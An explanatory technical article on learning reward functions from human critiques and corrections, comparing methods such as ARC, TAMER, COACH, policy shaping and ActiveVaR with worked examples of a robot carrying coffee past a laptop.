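# Learning reward functions from human corrections and critiques with fewer queries

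## Rewards, queries and the kinds of answer a teacher can give

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a machine infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour or answers. The machine learns a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and then plans or trains towards a high score. The best-established way to teach a reward function is by demonstration, in which the person performs the task and the machine observes. With corrections and critiques, the machine performs the task and the person either changes what it did or marks the parts that were wrong. This can be less work than another demonstration, and a machine that chooses well what to show may need only a few such answers.

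Writing a reward function by hand is often very hard for complex real-world tasks, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes. A programmer who rewards a delivery robot for speed and forgets to penalise spills will get a fast robot that spills things. A robot could instead copy the person's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, but a copied policy doesn't include the reasons for those actions. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) points out that a learner that knows the reasons can cope with being different from its teacher, such as having another kind of arm. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) adds that a learned reward typically carries over better to situations the teacher never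 showed.

### A cup, a laptop and three paths

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee past an open laptop, and can take path A, B or C. Each path is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in one attempt at the task. Two features, or measurable properties of the behaviour, matter here: how long the path is and how close it comes to the laptop. Path A is short and passes right beside the keyboard (length 2, closeness 3). Path B swings out a little (3, 1), and path C goes all the way round (5, 0). The reward is minus a weighted sum of the two:

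reward = −(length weight × length + closeness weight × closeness)

The learner can measure the features but does not know the weights, written together as w. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) make the same assumption in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, and describe it as a common one that keeps the calculations manageable.

To keep the arithmetic small, let the learner consider only three hypotheses about the weights and start by treating them as equally likely.

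| Hypothesis (length weight, closeness weight) | Path A | Path B | Path C | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, speed only (1, 0) | −2 | −3 | −5 | A |
| H2, balanced (1, 1) | −5 | −4 | −5 | B |
| H3, caution only (0, 1) | −3 | −1 | 0 | C |

### Why a few demonstrations leave the reward open

Suppose the person demonstrates path B. If the person never errs and only these three hypotheses are possible, the weights must be balanced. If other weights are possible too, the demonstration narrows them down only a little. B is the best path whenever neither weight is more than twice the other, so (1, 1), (3, 2) and (10, 10) all fit. (0, 0) also fits, because every path then scores zero and B ties with the rest.

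Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from observed good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behaviour. Researchers have known since the field began that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), used the term degeneracy for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues observe that if two rewards produce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart, and that comparisons cannot separate two rewards that rank all trajectories identically. Asking more questions does resolve uncertainty about what the teacher would do in situations not yet shown, which Lopes and colleagues distinguish from this built-in ambiguity.

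Whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm depends on how the robot will use the reward. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 10) rank every pair of paths the same way, so confusing them does no harm. The weights (1, 1) and (3, 2) both make B the best path past this laptop, but they can favor different paths elsewhere. Suppose a second room has two paths, one of length 4 and closeness 1, the other of length 1 and closeness 5. The long path wins under (1, 1), −5 to −6, but the short one wins under (3, 2), −13 to −14. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that even unlimited teaching in one environment can leave such ambiguity, and that changing the environment can remove some of it.

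Real teachers make the gap wider. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) argue in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching conveys some features of a task better than others. Someone guiding a heavy robot arm past a laptop may concentrate on the laptop and let the path get longer than they would like. Asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on the person who has just struggled to give one. That person will also find it hard to guess which further demonstration would be informative, and demonstrations are difficult to perform at all when a robot has many joints.

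### Four kinds of answer

A query is one request to the teacher for an answer about behaviour. The kinds of query differ in what the learner shows the teacher and how the teacher may respond.

| Kind of answer | What the learner shows | What the teacher may answer | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing, or just a starting point | A whole trajectory, which the teacher performs | The teacher guides the arm along B |
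| Comparison | Two or more trajectories | Which one is better | The teacher sees A and B and picks B |
| Critique | One trajectory | A judgement of the whole, or of each part | The teacher sees A and marks the stretch beside the laptop as bad |
| Correction | One trajectory | A changed version that is better | The teacher sees A and pushes the arm outwards until the path looks like B |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinctions. It defines a demonstration as independent of any trajectory the learner has produced, and a correction as a change to a particular imperfect trajectory. The corrected version must be better than the original but need not be the best possible, which is a weaker requirement than the one for a demonstration. The simplest judgement in the paper is a rating of a stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10,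 which is a very coarse form of critique.

Cui and Niekum use finer feedback. Their teacher divides a trajectory into contiguous segments and labels each one good or bad, because trajectories are rarely good or bad all the way through. This also makes trajectories hard to compare. If one starts badly and the other ends badly, it is not obvious which one a person should prefer. Comparisons are easy to give, but a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note. Identifying one of three equally likely hypotheses takes about 1.58 bits, so even in the cup example, no single two-way comparison is guaranteed to identify the right one.

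### From an answer to probabilities over rewards

People are inconsistent, so the learner needs a model in which a teacher usually, but not always, gives the answer that fits the true reward. Nearly all the work on corrections and critiques starts from some version of this one:

P(answer | w) ∝ exp(β × reward of the chosen behaviour under w)

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over every option the teacher had gives a probability. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the learner assumes that answers follow the true reward. The teacher picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by modeling a person who settles for good enough. The further below the best reward this person is willing to fall on average, the lower β is.

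Bayes' rule then turns the answer into a new set of probabilities over the weights:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward functions given the answers so far. The learner updates these probabilities again after the next answer.

With β = 1, a teacher comparing A and B would pick B with probability 0.27 under H1, where B is one point worse than A. The probability is 0.73 under H2, where B is one point better, and 0.88 under H3, where it is two points better. The three hypotheses started out equally likely, so if the teacher picks B, dividing each number by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 14% for H1, 39% for H2 and 47% for H3. The table compares this result with that of a demonstration of B, treated as a choice among all three paths, and repeats both with a more reliable teacher.

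| Answer | β | H1, speed only | H2, balanced | H3, caution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: B over A | 1 | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Comparison: B over A | 5 | 0.3% | 49.7% | 50% |
| Demonstration of B | 1 | 24% | 53% | 24% |
| Demonstration of B | 5 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |

A higher β makes each answer count for more. As β approaches infinity, each answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen behaviour must score at least as high as the rejected one, and the learner discards every w that violates it. This is efficient if the teacher is always right, but a single wrong answer can eliminate the true weights.

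Multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect on the formula as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β means little as a fact about the person until someone fixes the overall size of the weights.

### Every answer as a choice from a set

In the table above, the teacher chooses path B both times, but the reliable demonstration nearly rules out H3 while the comparison does not. The comparison includes only A and B, so a very cautious teacher would also choose B. When demonstrating, the teacher could have chosen path C but did not.

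Jeon and colleagues build their account, which they call reward-rational choice, on this observation. It treats every kind of answer as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. To interpret a new kind of answer, a designer has to specify the set of options and a "grounding", a rule that maps each option to robot behaviour. The options may be explicit (two trajectories on a screen) or implicit (everything the teacher could have demonstrated). The grounding is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a shove or a sentence. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and the grounding maps each push to the deformed path it would produce. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because the person could have done nothing. The learner therefore compares the path the robot was about to follow with one that stops at the moment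 of the switch.

The scheme also suggests reading praise and blame less literally, since people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground a punishment in the trajectory the person expected to see. For judgements of parts of a trajectory, they offer only a hypothetical case, in which the person picks the best segment of a given length.

One benefit is that different kinds of answer combine easily. If the answers are independent once the reward is fixed, the learner just multiplies their probabilities. The weak point, as the paper acknowledges, is the implicit set, because nobody observes which alternatives the person had in mind. If the teacher who demonstrated B had never noticed that C was possible, the 98.7% in the table is much too high.

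How informative an answer is also depends on the number of options the teacher chooses from. Larian and colleagues gave each kind of answer the same budget of five queries in a small test environment and measured how much of the space of weights remained possible. Demonstrations left the least, because each one implies that the shown behaviour beats many alternatives, while a comparison or a correction adds a single constraint. With unlimited answers, comparisons narrowed the weights most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including pairs of bad ones that a competent demonstrator would never perform. The five-query result counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, which favours demonstrations if they take the teacher longer.

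### Where critiques and active questions came from

Researchers used critique to teach robots before anyone used it to infer a reward. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), the teacher first demonstrated a task and then critiqued the robot's own attempt at it. The robot learned a control policy rather than a reward function.

*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that controlled five units fighting five enemies in a strategy game. It alternated between practising alone and showing a battle to a user, who could scroll back and forth and mark any possible action as good or bad. The game supplied the reward. A battle's score was the health left to the winning side, counted as negative for a loss. Ten people who did not know the system taught it, both with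 the practice sessions and without them. Using critiques alone, all ten produced a policy that at least matched the enemy, and nine reached a score of 50. A learner without critiques scored −7 on one map and 12 on the other after 500 practice battles. Surprisingly, only six users reached 50 when the system also practised. Judah and colleagues suspect that the waiting was to blame, since most users gave nearly twice as much advice when they did not have to sit through practice sessions.

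The number of labels was a poor guide to their value. On one map, 33 labels from one user produced a score of 160 without any practice. Another user gave 115 labels on the same map, and the score was −96 before practice and 93 after it.

Lopes and colleagues introduced active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, to reward inference in 2009. The cup example shows why the choice matters. Once a reliable teacher has picked B over A, only H2 and H3 are left. Both favour B over A, so repeating that question would reveal almost nothing, while asking about B and C would distinguish them. Later methods measure this difference as expected information gain. Lopes and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which the learner asks the teacher what to do in the state where the remaining reward functions disagree most about which action to take. In one toy problem, the learner had to find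 the peak of a curve, which was at 0.15. It asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, narrowing the range around the peak.

Their larger tests, all in simulation, gave mixed results. When only the goal's position in a 15-by-15 grid was unknown, active questions reached the same error as random ones with about a third of the samples. When every cell of a 10-by-10 grid could have its own unrelated reward, active questions had no apparent advantage, because an answer about one cell gives no information about the others and no question is much more useful than another. The savings from active questions depend on structure in the reward, which a short list of shared features provides.

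The reason for querying the teacher has not changed much since. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) is still motivated by the cost of human demonstrations. Merker and colleagues use comparisons to ask about the features that earlier teaching left unclear. In simulation, their method outperforms a standard active learner by up to 30.8% when queries are few.

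Lopes and colleagues still had the teacher give a small demonstration by naming the right action in a given state. Cui and Niekum objected that people are not used to judging the best action in a single situation out of context, and that a teacher may not know which actions the robot can take. In their method, the robot shows a whole trajectory and the person marks where it goes wrong.

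## How a critique becomes evidence about the reward

Cui and Niekum call their method ARC, for Active Reward learning from Critiques. After the teacher labels the segments of a trajectory good or bad, the learner copies each segment's label to every step in it. A step is a state-action pair, meaning a situation and what the robot did in it. In one set of tests, a simulated teacher divided each eight-step route across a grid into three segments on average, so about three judgements produced eight labelled steps. This gives the learner a lot of evidence for little work by the teacher, provided the learner interprets the copied labels correctly.

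### What a labelled step implies

A step's immediate reward is a poor guide to whether the step was right. A robot that heads straight for the laptop loses no reward on its first movement, only later when it gets close. ARC therefore evaluates a step by its Q-value, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that step and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Each hypothesis about the weights has its own Q-values, which the learner must find by solving a planning problem.

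If the teacher labels a step good, its likelihood is

P(good | w) = exp(β × Q-value of the action taken) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over every action the robot could have taken in that state. This is how Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, treats a demonstrated action, so a step the teacher approves counts exactly as much as a step the teacher performs. ARC adds a rule for disapproval:

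P(bad | w) = 1 − exp(β × Q-value of the action taken) / Z

The learner multiplies these numbers over all the labelled steps and updates the posterior as before.

### Marking path A as bad

Suppose the robot with the coffee makes only one decision, which path to take. The Q-value of each path is then its total reward from the earlier table. With β = 1, the chance that path A is labelled bad is 0.29 if only speed matters (H1), 0.79 under balanced weights (H2) and 0.96 if only caution matters (H3). These three probabilities produce the posterior in the first row below.

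| Label on path A | β | H1, speed only | H2, balanced | H3, caution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 14.4% | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| Bad | 5 | 0.3% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Good | 1 | 74.1% | 22.3% | 3.7% |
| Good | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The "bad" rows are almost the same as the rows for a comparison in which the teacher picked B over A. In both cases, the learner finds out that A loses but very little about what should win. Raising β doesn't help identify what should win, because A loses under both H2 and H3.

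With β = 1, a "good" label cuts the uncertainty from 1.58 bits to 0.98, while a "bad" label cuts it only to 1.44. Cui and Niekum expect "good" labels to be more informative in most tasks, since a state usually has more wrong actions than right ones and ruling out one wrong action leaves the others.

Real reward weights vary continuously, so they can't be listed in a table as three hypotheses can. ARC instead draws samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time where the probability is higher. The walk starts at a random reward function. At each step, the learner nudges the current reward function, works out the best policy and the Q-values under the nudged version, and compares how well the two versions fit the labels so far. The walk moves to the nudged version if it fits better. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the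 worse fit to the better one. Because only this ratio matters, the learner never has to add up the probabilities of all possible reward functions. Neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so Cui and Niekum keep one in twenty.

The procedure as printed records a reward function only when the walk moves, whereas the textbook version records the current one again each time the walk stays put. Without those repeats, the sample contains too few of the most probable rewards. This may just be a mistake in the pseudocode.

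### When "bad" means something else to the teacher

Cui and Niekum define a good action as an optimal one and a bad action as anything less, so a path that is slightly too long gets the same label as one that spills coffee on a keyboard. People may not use "bad" that way, and the instructions they receive seem to matter. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge moves in recorded games of Pac-Man, and used the judgements to guide a program that was also learning from the game's score. Everyone first judged without special instructions. The researchers then told half of them to press the "bad" button whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and the other half to press it only for a serious mistake.

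| Source of the judgements | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no special instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People, "bad" = could have done better | 447 | 371 |
| People, "bad" = serious mistake | 459 | 410 |

"Could have done better" is very close to ARC's definition of "bad", and it produced the least useful human data. The comparison isn't clean, because the instructions also differed in when people should praise a move and what their silence would mean. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a strict definition of "bad" gets the most useful feedback from a teacher. The same people stayed silent about 30% of the time. ARC doesn't allow silence, so a teacher who is unsure about a stretch has to call it good or bad.

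The table is also relevant to whether the teacher knows the best action. The simulated teacher marked every departure from its own winning policy as bad, even moves that would also have won. Human teachers taught better because they accepted several ways of winning.

ARC's formula also has a problem with ties. Cui and Niekum say that several actions can be optimal at once, but the probabilities of "good" across the actions in a state always add up to one. If two actions are equally good, each gets a probability of at most 0.5, however large β is. Under a reward function that is zero everywhere, no path is worse than any other, so "bad" should have probability zero, but the formula gives it a probability of two thirds on each of the three paths.

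In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) say critique is attractive because the teacher only has to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it. That is true of a loose judgement such as "that went well". But to give a label that means "nothing the robot could have done here was better", the teacher has to know what else the robot could have done, and ARC was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

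### One judgement, many labels

Copying a segment's label onto its steps causes two further problems. The first is overcounting. If the stretch beside the laptop has four steps, each as informative as the "bad" label on path A, the learner multiplies four likelihoods for a single judgement by the teacher. With β = 1, the posterior becomes 0.6% for H1, 31% for H2 and 69% for H3, compared with 14%, 38% and 47% if the judgement had counted once. If the judgement was a mistake, the learner counts that mistake four times. Cederborg and colleagues, whose algorithm also treats labels as independent, concede that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

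The other problem is that a bad stretch can contain good steps. Suppose the robot is already beside the keyboard and can carry on or turn back, and that turning back would add two units of length and one of closeness. Carrying on is now the better action under all three hypotheses, but a teacher who dislikes the whole stretch still marks it bad. With β = 1, the probability of that label is 0.12 under H1, 0.05 under H2 and 0.27 under H3. Combined with the "bad" label on the choice of path A, it raises the probability of H3 to 78% and cuts that of H2 from 38% to 11%. H3 gains only because turning back would be the smallest mistake under its weights. The learner has treated the teacher's objection to the robot's position as an objection to carrying on.

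Neither problem could have much effect in ARC's own experiments. The simulated teacher judged each action against the best policy under the true reward, so each label within a segment was correct on its own. Cui and Niekum also set β to 200, which suits a teacher that never errs. They left a study with human teachers for future work.

### Four readings of the same answer

Researchers who train a policy directly, without inferring a reward, have used "good" and "bad" in other ways.

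Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat feedback as a score for the action. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict the score and picks the action with the highest prediction. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), introduces COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the robot currently tends to do. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treats feedback as evidence about which action is best, as ARC does. For *INQUIRE*, a system that chooses among several kinds of question, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues built a simulated teacher that labels a whole trajectory good if its reward reaches a threshold.

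A hypothetical teacher cares only about caution, so paths A, B and C are worth −3, −1 and 0 to them. The robot shows the teacher path B.

| Reading | What the teacher compares B with | The teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the action (TAMER) | The teacher's own scale | Something between the scores for A and C |
| Advantage (COACH) | What the robot has been doing | Good if it used to take A, bad if it used to take C |
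| Best action (ARC, policy shaping) | The best available path | Bad, because C is better |
| Threshold (INQUIRE's simulated teacher) | A fixed pass mark | Good if the pass mark is −2, bad if it is −0.5 |

A wrong guess about the reading can make the reward estimate worse. If the robot used to take A, this teacher may well praise B as an improvement. ARC would treat the praise like a demonstration of B, and the probability of the correct hypothesis, caution only, would fall from 33% to 24% with β = 1.

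### What people seem to mean

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action relative to past behaviour. They asked workers on an online task marketplace to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two rounds, the dog either crossed forbidden squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers looked at how they rated the first step of the third round.

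The detour's average rating was 9.8 from people whose dog had broken the rule before, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. People praised or criticized the same step depending on what the dog had done before. ARC's definition would make the step bad every time, since the dog could have done better. The ratings don't quite fit an advantage either. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so people who had already seen the detour should have rated it near zero. People seem to have praised improvement when the dog had been doing badly, and otherwise judged it against the best route.

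COACH uses the feedback in place of the advantage in the policy update and does not learn a reward function. In a later version, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer can give only −1, 0 or +1, so the feedback sets the direction of the update but does not indicate how large the improvement was.

A learner can allow for people's expectations and still learn a reward. Jeon and colleagues propose treating praise for B from a person who expected A as a comparison that favors B over A. With β = 1, this reading raises caution only from 33% to 47%, whereas ARC's formula would have lowered it. But the learner has to guess what the person expected, and the dog experiment suggests that this is sometimes the robot's old habit and sometimes the best route.

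### Scores, labels and thresholds

Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the robot improves, and they wanted a learner that could adapt to those changes. Their main argument, though, was that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads, so TAMER looks only one step ahead instead of adding up future feedback. A learner that does add it up can fall into what MacGlashan and colleagues call positive reward cycles. For example, a robot that earns praise for each step towards a table can step back and then forward again to earn more.

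When a critique is treated as a score, faint praise can discourage a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a test to show this with a small wheeled robot that had to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They trained TAMER to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession. Later, with both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, and they gave it a single reward. It then drove forward, because one reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying, and the predicted score for staying fell below the score for moving. COACH avoids this problem because any praise strengthens the action it follows.

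Policy shaping avoids the question of size by counting labels. If d is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the probability that a label is correct, then

P(action is optimal) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C at 0.7, the value Cederborg and colleagues used, one "wrong" label leaves a 30% chance that the action is optimal, and three leave 7%. The formula allows more than one action to be optimal, although Griffith and colleagues then assume that the teacher has only one best action in mind. It also gives a teacher the same error rate everywhere. In ARC, mistakes are common when two actions are nearly equal and rare when they are far apart, which seems closer to how people err. More importantly, a label in policy shaping affects only the state where the teacher gave it, while in ARC it changes the weights, which apply everywhere.

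Griffith and colleagues compared their interpretation of labels with the common practice of turning them into extra reward. When the simulated teacher answered every time and was always right, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in the road-crossing game Frogger, while extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. A learner without a teacher scores 0 on this scale. However, the simulated teacher's labels did mean "optimal" or "not optimal", so the test shows the benefit of interpreting labels correctly but doesn't show that people use them this way.

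In INQUIRE, the simulated teacher calls a trajectory "good" if it passes a threshold, but the learner takes "good" to mean that the trajectory beat all the alternatives the learner sampled. This is ARC's formula applied to a whole trajectory. A teacher with balanced weights and a threshold of −5 would accept path A, and with β = 1 the learner would then assign 74% probability to speed only. Fitzgerald and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, though they warn about errors in binary answers. A mistaken "good" or "bad" can be the opposite of what the person meant, whereas a clumsy demonstration is still roughly right.

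### How much a misreading costs

Metz and colleagues simulated ratings in two ways, from the reward a stretch of behaviour collected and from how far it fell short of an expert's. The two were correlated, so the choice between them sometimes matters little. They can still differ, as with the robot beside the keyboard, which collects little reward even though it is doing the best it can.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues looked for a learner that could handle several interpretations of feedback. They tested three algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid, giving feedback as immediate rewards, correct-or-incorrect labels and advantages. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards, because it doesn't account for future reward, and had difficulty with advantages. Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future reward,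 did well with all three kinds of feedback, and so did a modified COACH. They also proved that the modified COACH converges with each kind if the trainer is consistent, though possibly only to a local optimum.

Adding up "correct" labels works as a reward despite the danger of reward cycles. If every correct action earns 1 and every other action earns 0, a robot that steps back to collect more praise earns 0 for that step, when a correct action would have earned 1. The highest total comes from being correct every time, which is the policy the teacher wanted.

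That robustness is of limited use to a reward learner. The proof for "correct" and "incorrect" labels requires only that the best behaviour under the feedback is also best under the true reward, so the two functions can otherwise be quite different. A robot that gets a point for each approved step will follow the teacher's route past this laptop, but the points don't include weights for path length and closeness to the laptop that it could use in another room.

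## Choosing which behaviour to show for critique

The robot with the coffee can ask for a critique of path A, B or C, and expects to learn about four times as much from A or C as from B. ARC chooses what to show by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights, averaged over the answers the teacher might give. Most later methods use the same measure or were designed in response to it.

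### Which path to show

Before asking, the learner works out how likely each label is and what posterior it would produce:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − [P(good) × uncertainty after "good" + P(bad) × uncertainty after "bad"]

With β = 1 and three equally likely hypotheses, the probability of a "good" label on path A is 0.32. A "good" label gives 0.6 bits of information and a "bad" label gives 0.14, so the expected gain is 0.32 × 0.6 + 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.29 bits.

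| Path shown | P(good) if H1, speed only | P(good) if H2, balanced | P(good) if H3, caution only | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.29 bits |
| B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.07 bits |
| C | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.29 bits |

Path B is a poor choice because a teacher who cares only about speed and one who cares only about caution are equally likely to approve of it, so neither label can separate H1 from H3. The label doesn't identify H2 very well either, because B is only one point better than the other paths under balanced weights, and a teacher this noisy would still call it bad 42% of the time.

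The learner is actually less sure what the teacher will say about B than about A. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, explain why that isn't a reason to ask. They rewrite the gain as a difference between two uncertainties:

expected information gain = learner's uncertainty about the answer − teacher's own uncertainty about the answer

The second term is an average over the hypotheses. The difference is 0.90 − 0.61 = 0.29 bits for path A and 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 bits for path B. Nearly all the unpredictability of a label on B comes from the teacher's noise, which the learner can't reduce by asking.

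A learner that ignores the second term can keep repeating an uninformative query. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 2023 method that requests demonstrations where the teacher's actions are hardest to predict. Their grid had a "jail" cell that the robot could not leave. Every action there was equally good, so the simulated teacher acted at random. The method chose the jail for every query and learned nothing useful. Two methods that used information gain found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

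The best question also depends on β. With β = 5, a critique of A gives 0.88 bits of information and a critique of B gives 0.85, because a reliable teacher would approve of B only if the weights were balanced. A learner with the wrong β can therefore choose the wrong questions and also misinterpret the answers.

### How ARC picks a trajectory

Scoring every possible trajectory is out of the question in most tasks. With four moves and eight steps, there are already 65,536 sequences of moves. Cui and Niekum use the following procedure instead:

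1. Sample reward functions from the current posterior.
2. Work out the best behaviour under each sampled reward. Each resulting trajectory is a candidate.
3. For the first step of a candidate, estimate the probability of "good" and "bad", and sample the posterior that each label would produce.
4. Measure how far each of these posteriors is from the current one, multiply each distance by the probability of its label, and add the two results.
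5. Assume that the teacher gives the expected label, add it to the evidence, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next step of the trajectory.
6. Add up the gains along the trajectory, multiplying by a further 0.9 for each later step, and show the candidate with the highest total.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Without the weighting, ARC would favour questions whose most informative answers are very unlikely. For example, if the learner is 99% sure that a step is good, a "bad" label would change its beliefs greatly, but it will almost never get one. With the weighting, the average divergence equals the expected information gain, so an exact calculation would again give 0.29 bits for path A.

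In step 5, ARC guesses one label for each earlier step instead of considering every combination of labels, as an exact calculation would. Later estimates depend on more guesses, so ARC reduces their weight by a factor of 0.9 per step, which gives the eighth step a little under half the weight of the first.

Cui and Niekum also considered building a trajectory greedily, by adding the most informative action at each step. They rejected this because the result can have any shape. For example, the robot might oscillate between two positions, which a person would struggle to judge. A trajectory that is optimal for a single reward function at least has a consistent aim. In the cup example, the candidates would be A, B and C, since each is the best path under one hypothesis.

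The procedure doesn't account for how many segments the teacher will have to mark. Cui and Niekum suggest subtracting a penalty each time the predicted label changes, which would favour trajectories with fewer segments, but they did not need it in their tests.

The main practical problem is computing time. ARC runs two random walks for every step of every candidate, one for each label, and each move in a walk requires solving a planning problem. When Brown and colleagues timed it on an 8-by-8 grid with 48 features, choosing one trajectory took 866 seconds on average, so a teacher would wait more than 14 minutes between critiques.

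### ARC against random questions and demonstrations

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 8-by-8 grids with 8, 16, 32 or 48 features, using 100 random grids for each feature count. They compared it with random trajectory queries and with the method of Lopes and colleagues, which queries the right action in the states where it is least certain. In each round, ARC and the random method showed a trajectory of up to eight steps, while the Lopes method queried demonstrations in eight separate states. Cui and Niekum measured policy loss, which is how far the learned behaviour falls short of the best behaviour under the true reward.

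After four rounds, ARC's performance was about halfway between those of the other two methods, with demonstrations doing best. After twelve rounds, it performed very close to demonstrations, and better than them on the grids with fewer features. Cui and Niekum had expected a slow start because ARC's estimates of information gain depend on its current beliefs, which are poor at first.

The demonstrations had two advantages in this comparison. Each one identified a best action, while many of ARC's labels only ruled an action out. The learner could also request demonstrations in any eight states, whereas a trajectory has to pass through neighbouring ones. A separate experiment by Bajgar and colleagues shows the effect of choosing states freely. Their learner learned more from a demonstrated trajectory than from a single demonstrated action, but less than from as many separate actions as the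 trajectory contained, demonstrated in states the learner chose.

ARC's strongest result is for labelling effort. On the 48-feature grids, it had a lower policy loss than both other methods for the same effort. This result depends on Cui and Niekum counting each cut point, label and demonstrated action as one unit of effort. A typical trajectory had three segments, and neighbouring segments always have opposite labels, so the teacher could describe a typical critique with two cut points and one label. That makes about three units, compared with eight for the demonstrations.

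These units may not be equal. The demonstrations are single moves, which a person might give with one key press, while someone marking a cut has to watch the trajectory first. If each cut or label took about 2.7 times as long as naming a move, a round of either method would take the same time. Cui and Niekum could not measure this because no people took part. In a separate test, they corrupted up to 40% of the simulated teacher's labels and found that lowering β improved the results when the labels were that noisy.

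The second task was more realistic, though still simulated. A robot learned where to put an object relative to two others on a table, using 32 features such as "one step left of object A". Cui and Niekum ran the task 100 times for each of four reward functions. After five rounds, ARC had a lower policy loss than both other methods. They attribute this partly to the task being small enough for a few labels to make ARC's predictions roughly accurate. The other reason they give is that one reward function had several equally good actions in some positions, which the demonstration method could not cover.

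### Looking for costly mistakes

A small example in Cui and Niekum's paper shows that learning about the reward and learning to behave well are different goals. On a 5-by-5 grid, the learner asked about one action at a time. Its third question reduced its measure of uncertainty by about 8 and policy loss by four percentage points. The fourth lowered uncertainty only from 151.7 to 150.4, but reduced policy loss from 24% to zero.

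Brown and colleagues therefore choose queries by how badly the robot might do. Their method, ActiveVaR, plans the best policy for the most probable reward function. For every starting state, it calculates how much this policy would lose under each of the other sampled rewards. The 95% value at risk is the loss that the robot has a 95% chance of not exceeding. The robot starts from the state where this value is highest, follows its current policy and asks for a critique of the result.

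Suppose the teacher has marked path A as bad, so that the probabilities are 14% for speed only, 39% for balanced weights and 47% for caution only. The robot would now take path C. It would lose nothing if only caution matters, one point under balanced weights and three points if only speed matters. The first two cases cover 86% of the probability, so the 95% value at risk is three points. The robot would show path C, and so would a learner using information gain, since the gain is now 0.25 bits for a critique of C and 0.21 bits for another critique of A.

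ActiveVaR is much faster than ARC because it doesn't need to predict the teacher's labels. It averaged 0.01 seconds per query, compared with 866 for ARC. Brown and colleagues describe it as three orders of magnitude faster, although their timings suggest nearly five. The 0.01 seconds presumably leaves out the time spent sampling rewards, which ActiveVaR also has to do after every answer.

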